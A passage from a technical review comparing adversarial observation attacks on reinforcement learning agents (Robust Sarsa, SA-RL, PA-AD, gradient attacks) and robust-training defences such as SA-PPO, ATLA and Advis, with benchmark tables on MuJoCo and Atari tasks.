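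The second sum is a smoothness penalty on the critic. Without it, the critic can have steep slopes that don't reflect real differences in value, and an attack that follows them goes in the wrong direction. Once the critic is trained, the attacker uses it in the corrected formula above.

Robust Sarsa falls between gradient attacks and learned attackers. It learns from the environment, and its critic accounts for the long-term consequences of an action. But the recorded episodes it learns from contain no attacks, so the critic estimates the victim's return as if interference stopped after the current step, even though the real attacker interferes at every step until the episode ends.

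### A trap that step-by-step attacks miss

Consider a car that chooses one of three routes and then has to steer correctly once. An attacker can make it choose any route and can also cause a steering error.

| Route | Return with correct steering | Return with a steering error |
|---|---|---|
| Main road | 10 | 8 |
| Cliff path | 9 | 0 |
| Muddy track | 7 | 6 |

Without an attacker, the car takes the main road, steers correctly and earns 10.

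Even with a perfect critic, Robust Sarsa compares the returns in the middle column. The muddy track has the lowest, so the attack sends the car there and then causes a steering error, and the car earns 6. A better attacker sends the car along the cliff path. If the car then steers correctly, it loses only 1 point, compared with 3 on the muddy track. But the attacker can cause an error at the cliff, and the car then earns 0.

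The other attacks do better only by luck. If the cliff path is a slight left and the muddy track a sharp right, MAD steers the car onto the track because that requires the larger change in steering. An attack on the preferred action only pushes the car off the main road. The car may well end up on the cliff path, because that is the agent's second choice, but the attack doesn't take the cliff into account.

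The correct values are in the last column, where the attacker continues to interfere. The three routes are then worth 8, 0 and 6, so the cliff path is the best choice for the attacker. Robust Sarsa stops after its first attack, but it would also find the cliff path if it trained a second critic on episodes in which that attack was active at every steering decision, whichever route the car took. In theory, each further round of this training produces an attack at least as strong as the last, and in a process with finitely many states and actions the rounds end at the optimal adversary.

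Sun and colleagues proved that this kind of failure isn't limited to one attack. They group the step-by-step attacks by whether they make the preferred action less likely, make the worst action more likely, minimize the estimated value, or maximize the change in the action distribution. For each group, they construct a decision process in which the attack can fail to find the optimal adversary. The proofs show that these failures are possible, but how much they matter on real tasks has to be measured by experiment.

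### The attacker's decision process

Planning an attack over a whole episode is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, because the attacker can treat a fixed victim as part of its environment. The attacker's action is the false observation $\hat{s}$, and its reward is the victim's with the sign reversed. The next state then has probability

$$\hat{p}(s' \mid s, \hat{s}) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s})\, p(s' \mid s, a)$$

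To enforce the budget in their 2020 proof, Zhang and colleagues let the attacker choose any observation but give it a large negative reward $C$ for choosing one outside the allowed set. If the victim's rewards are between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the attacker's total reward can't fall below −100 while it stays within the budget. Setting $C$ below −100 makes a single violation worse than any attack within the budget, so the best attacker never exceeds it. In practice, it's simpler to clip the perturbation to the budget.

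Standard theory also shows that the optimal adversary needs neither randomness nor memory. The same adversary is the most damaging one from every starting state, whereas the victim's best policy under attack can depend on the starting state.

The reduction depends on the victim being fixed, because a victim that kept learning would change the attacker's environment. A victim with memory causes a smaller problem. Its next action depends on earlier observations as well as the current one, so the attacker has to keep track of the past too. When Zhang and colleagues attacked agents with memory in 2021, they gave the attacker's network a memory of the same type.

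### SA-RL

SA-RL applies this reduction directly. Zhang and colleagues introduced it in 2021 as the "optimal" attack, in quotation marks because a neural network only approximates the optimal adversary. (Sun and colleagues gave it the name SA-RL.)

The attacker is a network that takes the true state and outputs a perturbation $\Delta$ with one number for each coordinate of the observation. The program adds $\Delta$ to the state, clips the result to the perturbation budget and passes it to the victim. After the victim acts, the program records the state, the perturbation, the negative of the victim's reward and the next state. Once it has a batch of these records, it updates the attacker with PPO, the same algorithm that trained the victim, which makes perturbations that led to low returns for the victim more likely.

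This procedure only requires the attacker to run the victim repeatedly, see the true states and rewards, and alter the victim's observations. The attacker doesn't need gradients from the victim or knowledge of its network.

The drawback is that the attacker must learn to choose many values. On Ant, it outputs 111 numbers at every step. A standard Atari observation has 28,224 numbers (four stacked frames of 84 by 84 pixels).

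At the start of training, a learned attacker's perturbations are random, so their effects mostly cancel out. Suppose that $n$ coordinates affect the victim's action equally. Moving all of them in the harmful direction has a total effect of $n$ units, while moving each in a random direction typically has a total effect of only $\sqrt{n}$. The harmful pattern is therefore about 3 times as effective as random noise for Hopper's 11 observation coordinates, 11 times for Ant's 111 and 168 times for an Atari observation. FGSM computes the harmful direction for every coordinate from a single gradient, whereas SA-RL must learn these directions by trial and error from the victim's rewards, which depend on all the coordinates at once.

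Russo and Proutiere shrank the problem by reducing the image to a few meaningful features, such as the positions of objects, and letting the attacker perturb those. But according to Sun and colleagues, choosing the features takes expert knowledge that is often hard to obtain.

### PA-AD

PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director) avoids the large output by splitting the attack into two parts. A false observation can only do harm by changing the victim's action, and there are usually far fewer actions than possible observations. Sun and colleagues therefore train a network, the director, to decide how the victim's action should change. A gradient search, the actor, then finds an observation within the budget that causes this change. Only the director uses reinforcement learning, again with the victim's reward reversed.

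What the director chooses depends on the victim. For a DQN agent, which always takes its highest-rated action, the director names a target action $\hat{a}$. If $\pi(a \mid \hat{s})$ is the softmax probability of an action, the actor solves

$$\max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \Big[\pi(\hat{a} \mid \hat{s}) - \max_{a \ne \hat{a}} \pi(a \mid \hat{s})\Big]$$

This maximizes the target action's margin over the highest-scoring alternative. If the margin is positive, the victim takes the target action. In an Atari game, the director chooses from at most 18 actions instead of setting 28,224 pixel values.

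If the victim samples its actions from a probability distribution, the director gives a direction in which to shift the probabilities, and the actor tries to shift them as far as it can in that direction. With three actions, the direction $(1, -1, 0)$ means moving probability from the second action to the first.

On the robot tasks, the victim's action is a list of motor torques, and the director outputs a target list $\hat{a}$. The actor looks for the observation that brings the victim's action closest to the target:

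$$\min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \|\pi(\hat{s}) - \hat{a}\|$$

Suppose a robot with one motor would apply a torque of 0.3, and the director's target is −1. If the lowest torque that any allowed observation can produce is 0.1, the actor picks an observation that produces 0.1. The director doesn't need to be given this limit. It learns whether targets like −1 are useful only from how the victim's reward changes after it sets them.

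Ant has 8 motors, so the director outputs 8 numbers where SA-RL outputs 111. Even an untrained director specifies changes in the victim's action, and the actor uses gradients to produce them. Sun and colleagues found that PA-AD therefore begins training at about the strength of MAD, while SA-RL begins at about the strength of random noise.

### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Sun and colleagues proved that restricting the director to directions doesn't exclude the best attack. By their Theorem 7, if the director's policy is optimal for its own decision process, the resulting perturbations form an optimal adversary. This holds for any process with finitely many states and actions, any fixed victim and any budget.

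For victims that choose actions at random, the proof relies on the fact that when the action probabilities in one state shift along a straight line, the victim's value keeps rising, keeps falling or stays the same. For example, if raising the probability of braking from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the return, raising it further to 0.7 can't bring the return back up. The attacker therefore does no worse by always pushing as far as the budget allows, and has to learn only the direction. The argument is simpler for a victim that always takes its top-rated action, because the attacker can cause only certain actions in each state and the director can request any of them.

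The theorem is for finite processes, while the robot tasks have continuous states and actions. The second argument still holds in principle, because any torque that an allowed observation can produce is a possible target, and a perfect actor would find an observation that produces it.

The guarantee applies only to a perfectly trained director with a perfect actor. SA-RL has the same kind of guarantee, since an optimal policy in its decision process is also an optimal adversary. In practice, deep reinforcement learning often produces policies that are far from optimal, whether it is training attackers or ordinary agents. The actor is also imperfect because, against vanilla agents, it takes a single FGSM step, which can miss the best observation in the box. For victims with stochastic policies, it also solves an approximate version of the problem that balances the size of the shift against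 its direction.

Attacks with the same guarantee can perform differently even on small tasks. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole and the state has four numbers, SA-RL and PA-AD reached the same strength. On MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to rock its way up a hill, PA-AD lowered the victim's return to −199.45, almost the minimum of −200, while SA-RL reached only −128 with the same amount of training. MountainCar's state has just two numbers, so the size of the attacker's output doesn't explain the gap. Sun and colleagues attribute it to sparse rewards. The victim loses one point at every step until it reaches the top, so the attacker gets the same reward for a useful perturbation as for a useless one and learns the difference only when the episode ends.

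A learned attacker can fail to beat a gradient attack. In Zhang and colleagues' 2021 tests of a PPO agent with memory but no robustness training, the return on Walker2d was 1,523 under the best SA-RL attacker and 1,259 under Robust Sarsa. The difference could be due to chance, because returns varied widely between episodes. An optimal adversary would have done at least as well as Robust Sarsa, but SA-RL at best matched it, despite a much larger search.

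### Vanilla agents on the robot tasks

The table shows average returns for vanilla PPO agents over 50 episodes. The critic column comes from Zhang and colleagues' 2021 paper and the PA-AD column from Sun and colleagues, who attacked agents that Zhang and colleagues released. The other columns are the same in both papers.

| Task | No attack | Random noise | Critic | MAD | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
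|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,464 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 3,007 | 3,424 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 5,761 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 4,934 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

Both learned attackers do more damage than every gradient attack on all four tasks, and Robust Sarsa does more damage than the attacks that learn nothing from the environment. The weak form of the critic attack used for PPO does less damage than random noise on Walker2d and HalfCheetah. The vanilla Ant agent keeps 87% of its return under the critic attack, so testing with that attack alone would make the agent look more robust than it is.

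The learned attackers' advantage is clearest on HalfCheetah and Ant. Robust Sarsa leaves both robots with a small positive return, and in the examples Zhang and colleagues show, they nearly stop moving. SA-RL makes them run backwards, which earns negative rewards for as long as it continues. Running backwards takes a coordinated sequence of movements, so causing it plausibly requires planning ahead. On Hopper and Walker2d, a fall ends the episode and the return can't go far below zero, so there is less to gain from better planning.

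On Ant, PA-AD lowers the return by 1,708 points more than SA-RL does. The director's smaller output should help most on this task. But PA-AD is also the stronger attack on Hopper and Walker2d, where SA-RL has only 11 and 17 numbers to choose, so PA-AD's head start and use of gradients probably matter too.

HalfCheetah is the exception: SA-RL lowers the return to −660 and PA-AD only to −356, a difference of more than five times the sampling error. PA-AD's one-step actor may have failed to find the observations its director required, but the results don't settle this. Both methods have the same theoretical optimum, so PA-AD must have fallen short of it on HalfCheetah and SA-RL on the other three tasks, and either may have fallen short on all four.

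### Vanilla agents on Atari

With the usual budget of one brightness level, PGD already reduces a vanilla DQN agent to the lowest possible score on Pong and Freeway, so a stronger attack could not lower it further. Sun and colleagues therefore used budgets between about a twentieth and a quarter of a brightness level. They trained both learned attackers for 5 million frames with the same algorithm and averaged the results over 1,000 episodes. The momentum attack is a ten-step version of the attack on the preferred action, in which each step keeps some of the previous step's direction. The critic attack uses the DQN agent's own Q-network.

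| Game | No attack | Random noise | FGSM | Momentum | Critic | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | −10 | −14 | 14 | 20 | −21 |
| Freeway | 34 | 34 | 12 | 12 | 15 | 34 | 9 |
| RoadRunner | 46,278 | 44,725 | 17,012 | 15,823 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Boxing | 96 | 95 | 53 | 52 | 88 | 94 | 19 |
| Seaquest | 10,650 | 8,177 | 3,820 | 2,337 | 6,468 | 8,152 | 2,304 |

SA-RL hardly does better than random noise, as expected when an attacker has to learn tens of thousands of pixel changes by trial and error. It did no better against agents trained with A2C, which learns a stochastic policy, and didn't lower their return by more than about 1% in any of the six games tested. SA-RL might still work on images, but it would need far more training.

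PA-AD produces the lowest return in every row, but by varying margins. The margin over the gradient attacks is large on Boxing and RoadRunner but only three points on Freeway, and on Seaquest PA-AD and the momentum attack are effectively tied. Planning ahead adds little when attacking the preferred action already does most of the possible damage.

The relative strength of the gradient attacks varies by game. The critic attack is much stronger than FGSM on RoadRunner and much weaker on Pong. It aims for the worst action, while FGSM aims for any action but the best. Aiming for the worst action is not always more effective, because the Q-network may estimate the values of the worst actions inaccurately, and an action far below the agent's top choice is harder to trigger within a small perturbation budget.

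### Access, dimension and cost

The attacks also differ in what they require from the victim.

| Attack | Needs the victim's gradients | Learns by running the victim | View of later steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, PGD, MAD | Yes | No | None |
| Critic attack | Yes, and a critic | No | Assumes no further attack |
| Robust Sarsa | Yes | Yes | Assumes no further attack |
| SA-RL | No | Yes | Assumes the attack continues |
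| PA-AD | Yes | Yes | Assumes the attack continues |

An attacker who can't read the victim's weights could still use SA-RL if they can run the victim many times. Gradient attacks are also possible without the weights, but they can be weaker. In the Snooping attack by Inkawhich and colleagues, the attacker trains an imitation of the victim from recorded states and actions, runs a gradient attack on the imitation, and feeds the resulting perturbed observations to the real victim. When Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2021 using MAD on the imitation, vanilla PPO kept a return of 3,668 on Ant, compared with 1,759 when MAD used the victim's own gradients. On Walker2d and HalfCheetah, attacking through the imitation worked slightly better than using the victim's gradients. PA-AD could also attack through an imitation, but its optimality theorem would no longer apply.

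Gradient attacks such as FGSM and MAD need no training, only a few passes through the network at each step. Learned attackers need millions of steps in the environment. Sun and colleagues report these average training times for a single attacker:

| Task | Training steps | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2 million | 1.92 hours | 1.46 hours |
| HalfCheetah | 2 million | 1.76 hours | 1.40 hours |
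| Ant | 5 million | 4.88 hours | 3.76 hours |

PA-AD is 20% to 24% faster than SA-RL because its network has fewer outputs, which saves more time than the extra gradient step adds. SA-RL would be faster on a task with many more action dimensions than observation dimensions.

A full evaluation takes much more computing time than training one attacker, because training results vary and the published figures come from the best of many attackers. Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 SA-RL attackers for each victim, and Sun and colleagues trained 50 PA-AD attackers. At the speeds in the table, evaluating one Ant agent this way would take roughly 490 to 980 hours with SA-RL and 190 hours with PA-AD. For Robust Sarsa, both groups trained 30 critics and reported the strongest result.

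PA-AD needs the victim's gradients, which are available to anyone testing their own agent. If those gradients point in unhelpful directions, though, the actor may fail to find a harmful observation that exists, and the director can't make up for this. SA-RL avoids this problem because it doesn't use the victim's gradients, but it works poorly with large observations.

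## SA-PPO on continuous control under learned attackers

SA-PPO withstands gradient attacks much better than vanilla PPO. Learned attackers remove a large part of that advantage on some tasks and almost none of it on others.

### Four tasks, five attacks

Sun and colleagues published the most complete results. They ran PA-AD against SA-PPO agents that Zhang and colleagues had already trained and attacked in other ways. Each task has one agent, the median of 21 training runs in a ranking that used no learned attacker.

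The agent doesn't learn during the tests and always takes its mean action. Each return is an average over 50 episodes at the task's usual budget. For Robust Sarsa, SA-RL and PA-AD, the table gives the result of the strongest of many trained attackers.

| Task | No attack | Critic | MAD | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,705 | 3,789 | 2,652 | 1,130 | 1,076 | 856 |
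| Walker2d | 4,487 | 4,875 | 3,668 | 3,808 | 2,908 | 1,042 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,632 | 3,589 | 3,624 | 3,283 | 3,028 | 2,512 |
| Ant | 4,292 | 4,805 | 4,662 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 |

PA-AD produces the lowest return on every task. The critic attack is ineffective here, since on three of the four tasks the agent earns more under it than with no attack.

The attack needed to reveal the agent's weakness differs by task. On Hopper, Robust Sarsa already causes most of the loss in return, and its result is within sampling error of SA-RL's. On Walker2d, the agent keeps 85% of its clean return under Robust Sarsa but 23% under PA-AD. On Ant, most of the loss appears only under PA-AD, and even SA-RL fails to reveal it. The HalfCheetah agent is the most robust, keeping 69% of its clean return under PA-AD.

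### How far gradient attacks overstated robustness

Someone who tested these agents only with the critic and MAD attacks would have reported the lower of those two returns as the worst case. The overstatement is the amount by which that figure exceeds the lowest return under a learned attacker, as a share of clean return:

$$\text{overstatement} = \frac{\min(J_{\text{critic}}, J_{\text{MAD}}) - \min(J_{\text{SA-RL}}, J_{\text{PA-AD}})}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

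On Hopper this is $(2{,}652 - 856)/3{,}705$, or 48%. The last column applies the same calculation to the vanilla PPO agents.

| Task | SA-PPO, lowest under gradient attacks | SA-PPO, lowest under learned attackers | Overstatement, SA-PPO | Overstatement, vanilla PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,652 | 856 | 48% | 39% |
| Walker2d | 3,668 | 1,042 | 59% | 46% |
| HalfCheetah | 3,589 | 2,512 | 30% | 35% |
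| Ant | 4,662 | −1,296 | 139% | 76% |

The figure for Ant exceeds 100% because the return falls below zero. The figure also depends on a clean return that looks too low, since the same agent earned 4,986 under random noise. Using 4,986 as the clean return gives 119%.

Apart from sampling error, these are low estimates, because a stronger attacker would widen the gap. Adding Robust Sarsa to the gradient attacks narrows the gap to 7% on Hopper and 21% on HalfCheetah. The gap doesn't change on Walker2d, where MAD does more damage than Robust Sarsa, and on Ant it is still 110%.

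On three of the four tasks, testing with gradient attacks overestimates SA-PPO's robustness more than it does vanilla PPO's. This is probably because the MAD attack maximizes the same quantity that SA-PPO's penalty reduces in training, so testing SA-PPO with MAD is close to checking whether training reduced that quantity.

Small changes in action can still do a lot of harm if they are coordinated across steps. For the 2020 SA-PPO agent on Walker2d, the certified limit on the KL divergence allows the mean action to move by about 0.4 standard deviations of the policy's noise. At each step, MAD pushes the mean action that far in whichever direction moves it most, so pushes at different steps may partly cancel. A learned attacker can push the same joint in one direction for many steps until the robot loses its balance.

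### The advantage over vanilla PPO

An agent trained with the smoothness penalty can lose much of its return under a learned attacker and still earn more than an agent trained without it. The table compares the two agents, each under the learned attacker that lowered its return the most. The last column gives SA-PPO's lead counting only the critic and MAD attacks.

| Task | Vanilla PPO | SA-PPO | Lead under learned attackers | Lead under gradient attacks |
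|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 160 | 856 | 696 | 1,242 |
| Walker2d | 804 | 1,042 | 238 | 799 |
| HalfCheetah | −660 | 2,512 | 3,172 | 1,753 |
| Ant | −2,580 | −1,296 | 1,284 | 2,903 |

On HalfCheetah, SA-PPO's lead over the vanilla agent is larger under learned attackers, because they can make the vanilla agent run backwards but not the SA-PPO agent. On Walker2d, little of the lead remains under PA-AD. It was 1,822 points under SA-RL, the strongest attack on both Walker2d agents before PA-AD. The lead on Ant has little practical value, since both agents fail at the task.

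Whether the penalty is worth using also depends on how often an attacker is present. On HalfCheetah, SA-PPO's return is 3,485 points lower than vanilla PPO's without an attack and 3,172 points higher under attack, so its average return is higher only if the strongest attacker is active in more than 52% of episodes. The threshold for Ant is also 52%, or 35% if the clean return is really 4,986. Hopper and Walker2d have no such threshold, because SA-PPO's clean return there is at least as high as vanilla PPO's.

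### Training with a learned attacker

A natural response to learned attackers is to train the agent against one, as Zhang and colleagues did in 2021 with ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries). ATLA first holds the agent fixed and updates an SA-RL attacker on a batch of episodes. It then holds the attacker fixed and updates the agent on episodes in which the agent sees only the attacker's false observations, repeating both steps until training ends. Training the agent on the true states instead gave worse results.

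ATLA is based on the idea that an agent can fail in two ways. Its network may react too strongly to a small change in input, which a smoothness penalty addresses. But a false observation can also mislead a policy that has no neural network, such as the table-based agent in the grid maze.

Memory can help an agent handle misleading observations. Against a fixed attacker, each observation gives the agent only partial information about the true state, and earlier observations help it infer the rest. In the maze, a standard solver for such problems found a controller with eight internal states that almost eliminated the attack's effect. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tried ATLA with an LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that carries information from one step to the next.

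This table gives the lowest return under the six types of attack in the 2021 paper, which did not yet include PA-AD.

| Task | SA-PPO | ATLA, no memory | ATLA with LSTM | ATLA with LSTM and smoothness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,076 | 976 | 1,224 | 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 2,908 | 2,213 | 3,219 | 3,239 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,028 | 2,170 | 2,485 | 4,806 |
| Ant | 2,511 | 33 | 716 | 3,765 |

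Without memory, ATLA does worse than SA-PPO on all four tasks. Zhang and colleagues write that it does better on Hopper and Walker2d, but the scores they report are worse on both. Memory alone isn't enough either. A PPO agent with an LSTM and no robustness training fell to −886 on HalfCheetah and −513 on Ant.

Adding the smoothness penalty to ATLA with an LSTM raised the worst-attack return from 716 to 3,765 on Ant and from 2,485 to 4,806 on HalfCheetah. It made no measurable difference on Walker2d. The penalty doesn't depend on how strong the training attacker is. It probably helps most on Ant because SA-RL learns slowly on Ant's large observations, so the agent trains against a weaker attacker than it could face later.

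A stronger penalty can't replace training against an attacker, at least on Hopper. Zhang and colleagues raised SA-PPO's regularization weight step by step, but no setting matched their ATLA agents under the strongest attack.

### What PA-AD left of these agents

Sun and colleagues attacked the agents that combined ATLA, an LSTM and the smoothness penalty. They also trained their own version, PA-ATLA, which uses PA-AD instead of SA-RL as the training attacker. Each cell below gives clean return, then the lowest return under any attack they tried, including PA-AD.

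| Task | SA-PPO | ATLA with LSTM and penalty | PA-ATLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,705 / 856 | 3,291 / 1,232 | 3,449 / 1,529 |
| Walker2d | 4,487 / 1,042 | 3,842 / 1,224 | 4,178 / 2,248 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,632 / 2,512 | 6,157 / 2,576 | 6,289 / 3,840 |
| Ant | 4,292 / −1,296 | 5,359 / 220 | 5,469 / 2,986 |

PA-AD cut the combined agent's worst-attack return on Ant from 3,765 to 220. On HalfCheetah, it cut the return from 4,806 to 2,576, which is within sampling error of SA-PPO's. The combined agent had led SA-PPO there by 1,778 points in the 2021 tests, and its return without an attack is still far higher than SA-PPO's.

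These agents also appeared more robust under gradient attacks than they were. The same calculation gives 26% on Hopper, 68% on Walker2d, 52% on HalfCheetah and 94% on Ant. Sun and colleagues did not attack the ATLA agents trained without the penalty, so their results can't show how much of the penalty's 3,000-point gain on Ant would remain under PA-AD.

PA-ATLA has the highest worst-attack return on every task, but it had an advantage in this test because it trained against PA-AD, the attacker that did the most damage to the other agents. On Hopper, its lowest return was 1,529 under SA-RL, compared with 2,521 under PA-AD. Agents trained against one attacker seem to adapt partly to that attacker.

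The other advantage is longer training. ATLA and PA-ATLA trained for 5 million steps on the three smaller tasks, compared with 2 million for SA-PPO. Sun and colleagues also report agents trained for only 2 million steps:

| Task | SA-PPO | ATLA, 2 million steps | PA-ATLA, 2 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 856 | 477 | 1,024 |
| Walker2d | 1,042 | 516 | 1,072 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,512 | 856 | 1,670 |

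With equal training, SA-PPO has a higher worst-attack return than ATLA on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. Its return is close to PA-ATLA's on Hopper and Walker2d and well above it on HalfCheetah. On Ant, however, PA-ATLA reached 2,403 after 5 million steps, while SA-PPO ended at −1,296 after 10 million.

Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues (2024), in *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, argue that agents trained against a particular attacker are robust only to that attacker. As evidence, they report that random perturbations with a budget of 0.15 cut PA-ATLA's return from 3,449 to 1,564 on Hopper and from 6,289 to 3,414 on HalfCheetah. This budget is twice the usual one for Hopper but the usual one for HalfCheetah. On HalfCheetah, Sun and colleagues measured a return of 6,215 under random noise for an agent with the same clean return. The two groups may have generated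 the noise differently. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the Hopper result under SA-RL is better evidence that PA-ATLA adapts to its training attacker.

### Retests with 2,328 attackers

WocaR-RL is designed to make agents robust over whole episodes without training an attacker. In *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) compared it with SA-PPO, Radial, ATLA and PA-ATLA on the same four tasks. They report that it often had the highest return under attack, especially under PA-AD, and that on three of the tasks it needed half as many training steps as Radial and ATLA. Adding WocaR-RL's state weighting to SA-PPO's penalty also made SA-PPO more robust on HalfCheetah.

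In September 2026, Andam and colleagues retrained all of these methods for 2 million steps with the same small network, then attacked each agent with 432 Robust Sarsa, 600 SA-RL and 1,296 PA-AD attackers. They removed the smoothness penalty from every method except SA-PPO to isolate what each method contributes. Their companion paper adds the penalty back to Radial and WocaR-RL and tests the three RaC methods, which adjust the regularization weight during training. The table gives worst-attack returns from both papers. Neither paper covers Ant or reports vanilla PPO under attack.

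| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 1,129 | 401 | 3,796 |
| Radial | 859 | 543 | 4,028 |
| Radial + SA penalty | 1,054 | 3,977 | 4,614 |
| WocaR-RL without SA penalty | 596 | 185 | −89 |
| WocaR-RL + SA penalty | 1,151 | 4,444 | 4,397 |
| ATLA | 869 | 222 | 343 |
| PA-ATLA | 615 | 1,624 | 1,934 |
| Advis | 1,569 | 2,155 | 4,111 |
| RaC-SA | 1,074 | 3,866 | 4,802 |
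| RaC-Radial | 1,487 | 4,644 | 3,728 |
| RaC-Mono | 1,157 | 1,603 | 4,670 |

SA-PPO ranks fifth of the eleven on Hopper, seventh on HalfCheetah and ninth on Walker2d. No method does well on Hopper, where the best agent's worst-attack return is only 1,569. On the other two tasks, several agents score above 4,000.

WocaR-RL's collapse doesn't directly contradict the 2022 results, because the original method includes the penalty. With the penalty restored, WocaR-RL has the second-highest return on Walker2d and beats SA-PPO by 601 points on HalfCheetah. The retest shows that WocaR-RL's estimate of return under attack gives little protection on its own.

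ATLA and PA-ATLA also ran here, but without memory and with less training than in the original papers. Under those conditions, SA-PPO beats both on Hopper and HalfCheetah. In Sun and colleagues' results at 2 million steps, SA-PPO also beat both on HalfCheetah, but PA-ATLA was slightly ahead on Hopper. On Walker2d, PA-ATLA is ahead of SA-PPO by about 1,200 points.

### Advis

Advis (adversarial importance sampling) is Andam and colleagues' own method. It estimates the return under attack from ordinary episodes, with no attacker and no additional network, and uses the estimate as a training penalty. Convex relaxation first gives the worst probability $\pi^{wc}$ that an attacker could assign to each action the agent took, as in Radial. Each episode then gets a weight

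$$\rho = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi^{wc}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

and the estimated return under attack is the average of the episode returns multiplied by their weights.

Suppose a car brakes with probability 0.9 and earns 10, or accelerates with probability 0.1 and earns 0. If it brakes in nine of ten episodes, its average return is 9. If an attacker could lower the probability of braking to 0.6, each braking episode gets a weight of $0.6/0.9 = 0.67$. The weighted average is then $9 \times 0.67 \times 10 / 10 = 6$, which is the car's expected return under attack.

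Over long episodes these weights become useless. If every step contributed a ratio of 0.99, the weight after 1,000 steps would be about 0.00004. Advis therefore multiplies the ratios only over short windows of an episode. It also raises the training budget gradually, and its more stable versions divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes. The estimate is still rough because the formula picks the worst case separately for each action, and no single false observation would produce all of those probabilities together.

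Advis has the highest worst-attack return on all three tasks among the six methods in its own paper. When the companion paper's agents are included, RaC-SA and both combinations with the SA penalty beat Advis on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. Advis still leads on Hopper, but its clean return there, 2,600, is the second lowest of the eleven methods.

Advis's lead over SA-PPO on Hopper also depends on the attack budget. Under Robust Sarsa, Advis earns 2,006 to SA-PPO's 1,366 at a budget of 0.05, but 1,116 to 1,079 at 0.1. On HalfCheetah, Advis stays ahead at all three budgets tested.

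Andam and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with A3C instead of PPO, testing the agents only against Robust Sarsa attacks. Under attack, the returns of agents trained with the SA penalty fell to 992 on Hopper, 714 on Walker2d and 3,638 on HalfCheetah. These returns are lower than SA-PPO's under the same attack but follow the same pattern across tasks, so the pattern isn't specific to PPO.

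### SA-PPO's low score on Walker2d

The SA-PPO agent that fell to 401 on Walker2d had a clean return of 6,129. Andam and colleagues report the interquartile mean, which ignores the best quarter of episodes. The agent's ordinary mean would be higher, because its returns under this attack varied widely (standard deviation 2,097). An agent that earned 400 in five of every six episodes and 6,000 in the sixth would have about that spread, with an interquartile mean of 400 and an ordinary mean of 1,333.

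Only a few attackers push the return this low. Andam and colleagues also averaged each agent's return over its most damaging attackers. On Walker2d, Advis beats SA-PPO when the average covers the worst 2% or fewer (about 47 of the 2,328 attackers), and SA-PPO is ahead when it covers more. An attacker with time for a long search will find one of the 47, so the low score still matters for security, though it matters less if the concern is faulty sensors.

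The regularization weight may be part of the problem. Andam and colleagues tried four weights for SA-PPO, none above 0.1, while Zhang and colleagues searched up to 1. RaC-SA, whose weight changes during training, did far better with the same penalty, and so did the agent that combined it with Radial. So the smoothness penalty can contribute to a robust agent on this task, even though the SA-PPO agent that Andam and colleagues selected wasn't robust.

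### Robust Sarsa catches up

In the 2026 tests, PA-AD was no longer the most damaging attack in most cases. Robust Sarsa produced the lowest return in 17 of the 33 combinations of method and task, SA-RL in 12 and PA-AD in 4, although more than half of the attackers were PA-AD.

The change in SA-PPO's results is clearest on Walker2d. In the earlier tests, the agent's return was 3,808 under Robust Sarsa and 1,042 under PA-AD. In the 2026 tests, it was 803 under Robust Sarsa, 591 under PA-AD and 401 under SA-RL. The agents differ, but the 2026 tests also tried 432 settings for Robust Sarsa instead of 30, so part of Robust Sarsa's earlier weakness may have come from too small a search. The 2026 results don't include the critic or MAD attacks, so the overstatement can't be recalculated for the newer agents.

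### Three evaluations of SA-PPO

The 2025 BAR-PPO experiments by Li, Lv and colleagues also tested SA-PPO against two learned attackers. That makes three evaluations of separately reported SA-PPO agents. The table gives the worst-attack return in each and, in parentheses, the share of clean return the agent kept.

| Task | Sun and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Andam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
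| Hopper | 856 (23%) | 1,286 (37%) | 1,129 (32%) |
| Walker2d | 1,042 (23%) | 997 (20%) | 401 (7%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,512 (69%) | 1,443 (30%) | 3,796 (77%) |
| Ant | −1,296 | 2,355 (44%) | – |

In all the evaluations, SA-PPO loses most of its return on Hopper and Walker2d under a well-trained attacker, whichever group trained the agent. In the two evaluations that include vanilla PPO, SA-PPO does better than vanilla PPO under attack on every task. In Li and colleagues' results, its lead was 1,207 points on Hopper, 661 on Walker2d, 1,656 on HalfCheetah and 5,462 on Ant.

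The HalfCheetah results vary more. Andam and colleagues chose the agent that did best under attack from their search over settings, while the other two groups reported a median agent, so the 2026 tests would be expected to show a higher return. This difference in selection doesn't explain why Li and colleagues' agent scored 1,069 points lower under attack than the one Sun and colleagues tested.

The results disagree most on Ant. Sun and colleagues report a return of −1,296, which is the most striking evidence against SA-PPO but comes from one agent. Li and colleagues' agent still had a return of 2,355 at the end of a similar test. Either the first agent was unusually fragile or the second faced weaker attackers. Running the same attackers against both agents would show which.

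## SA-DQN on Atari games under attack

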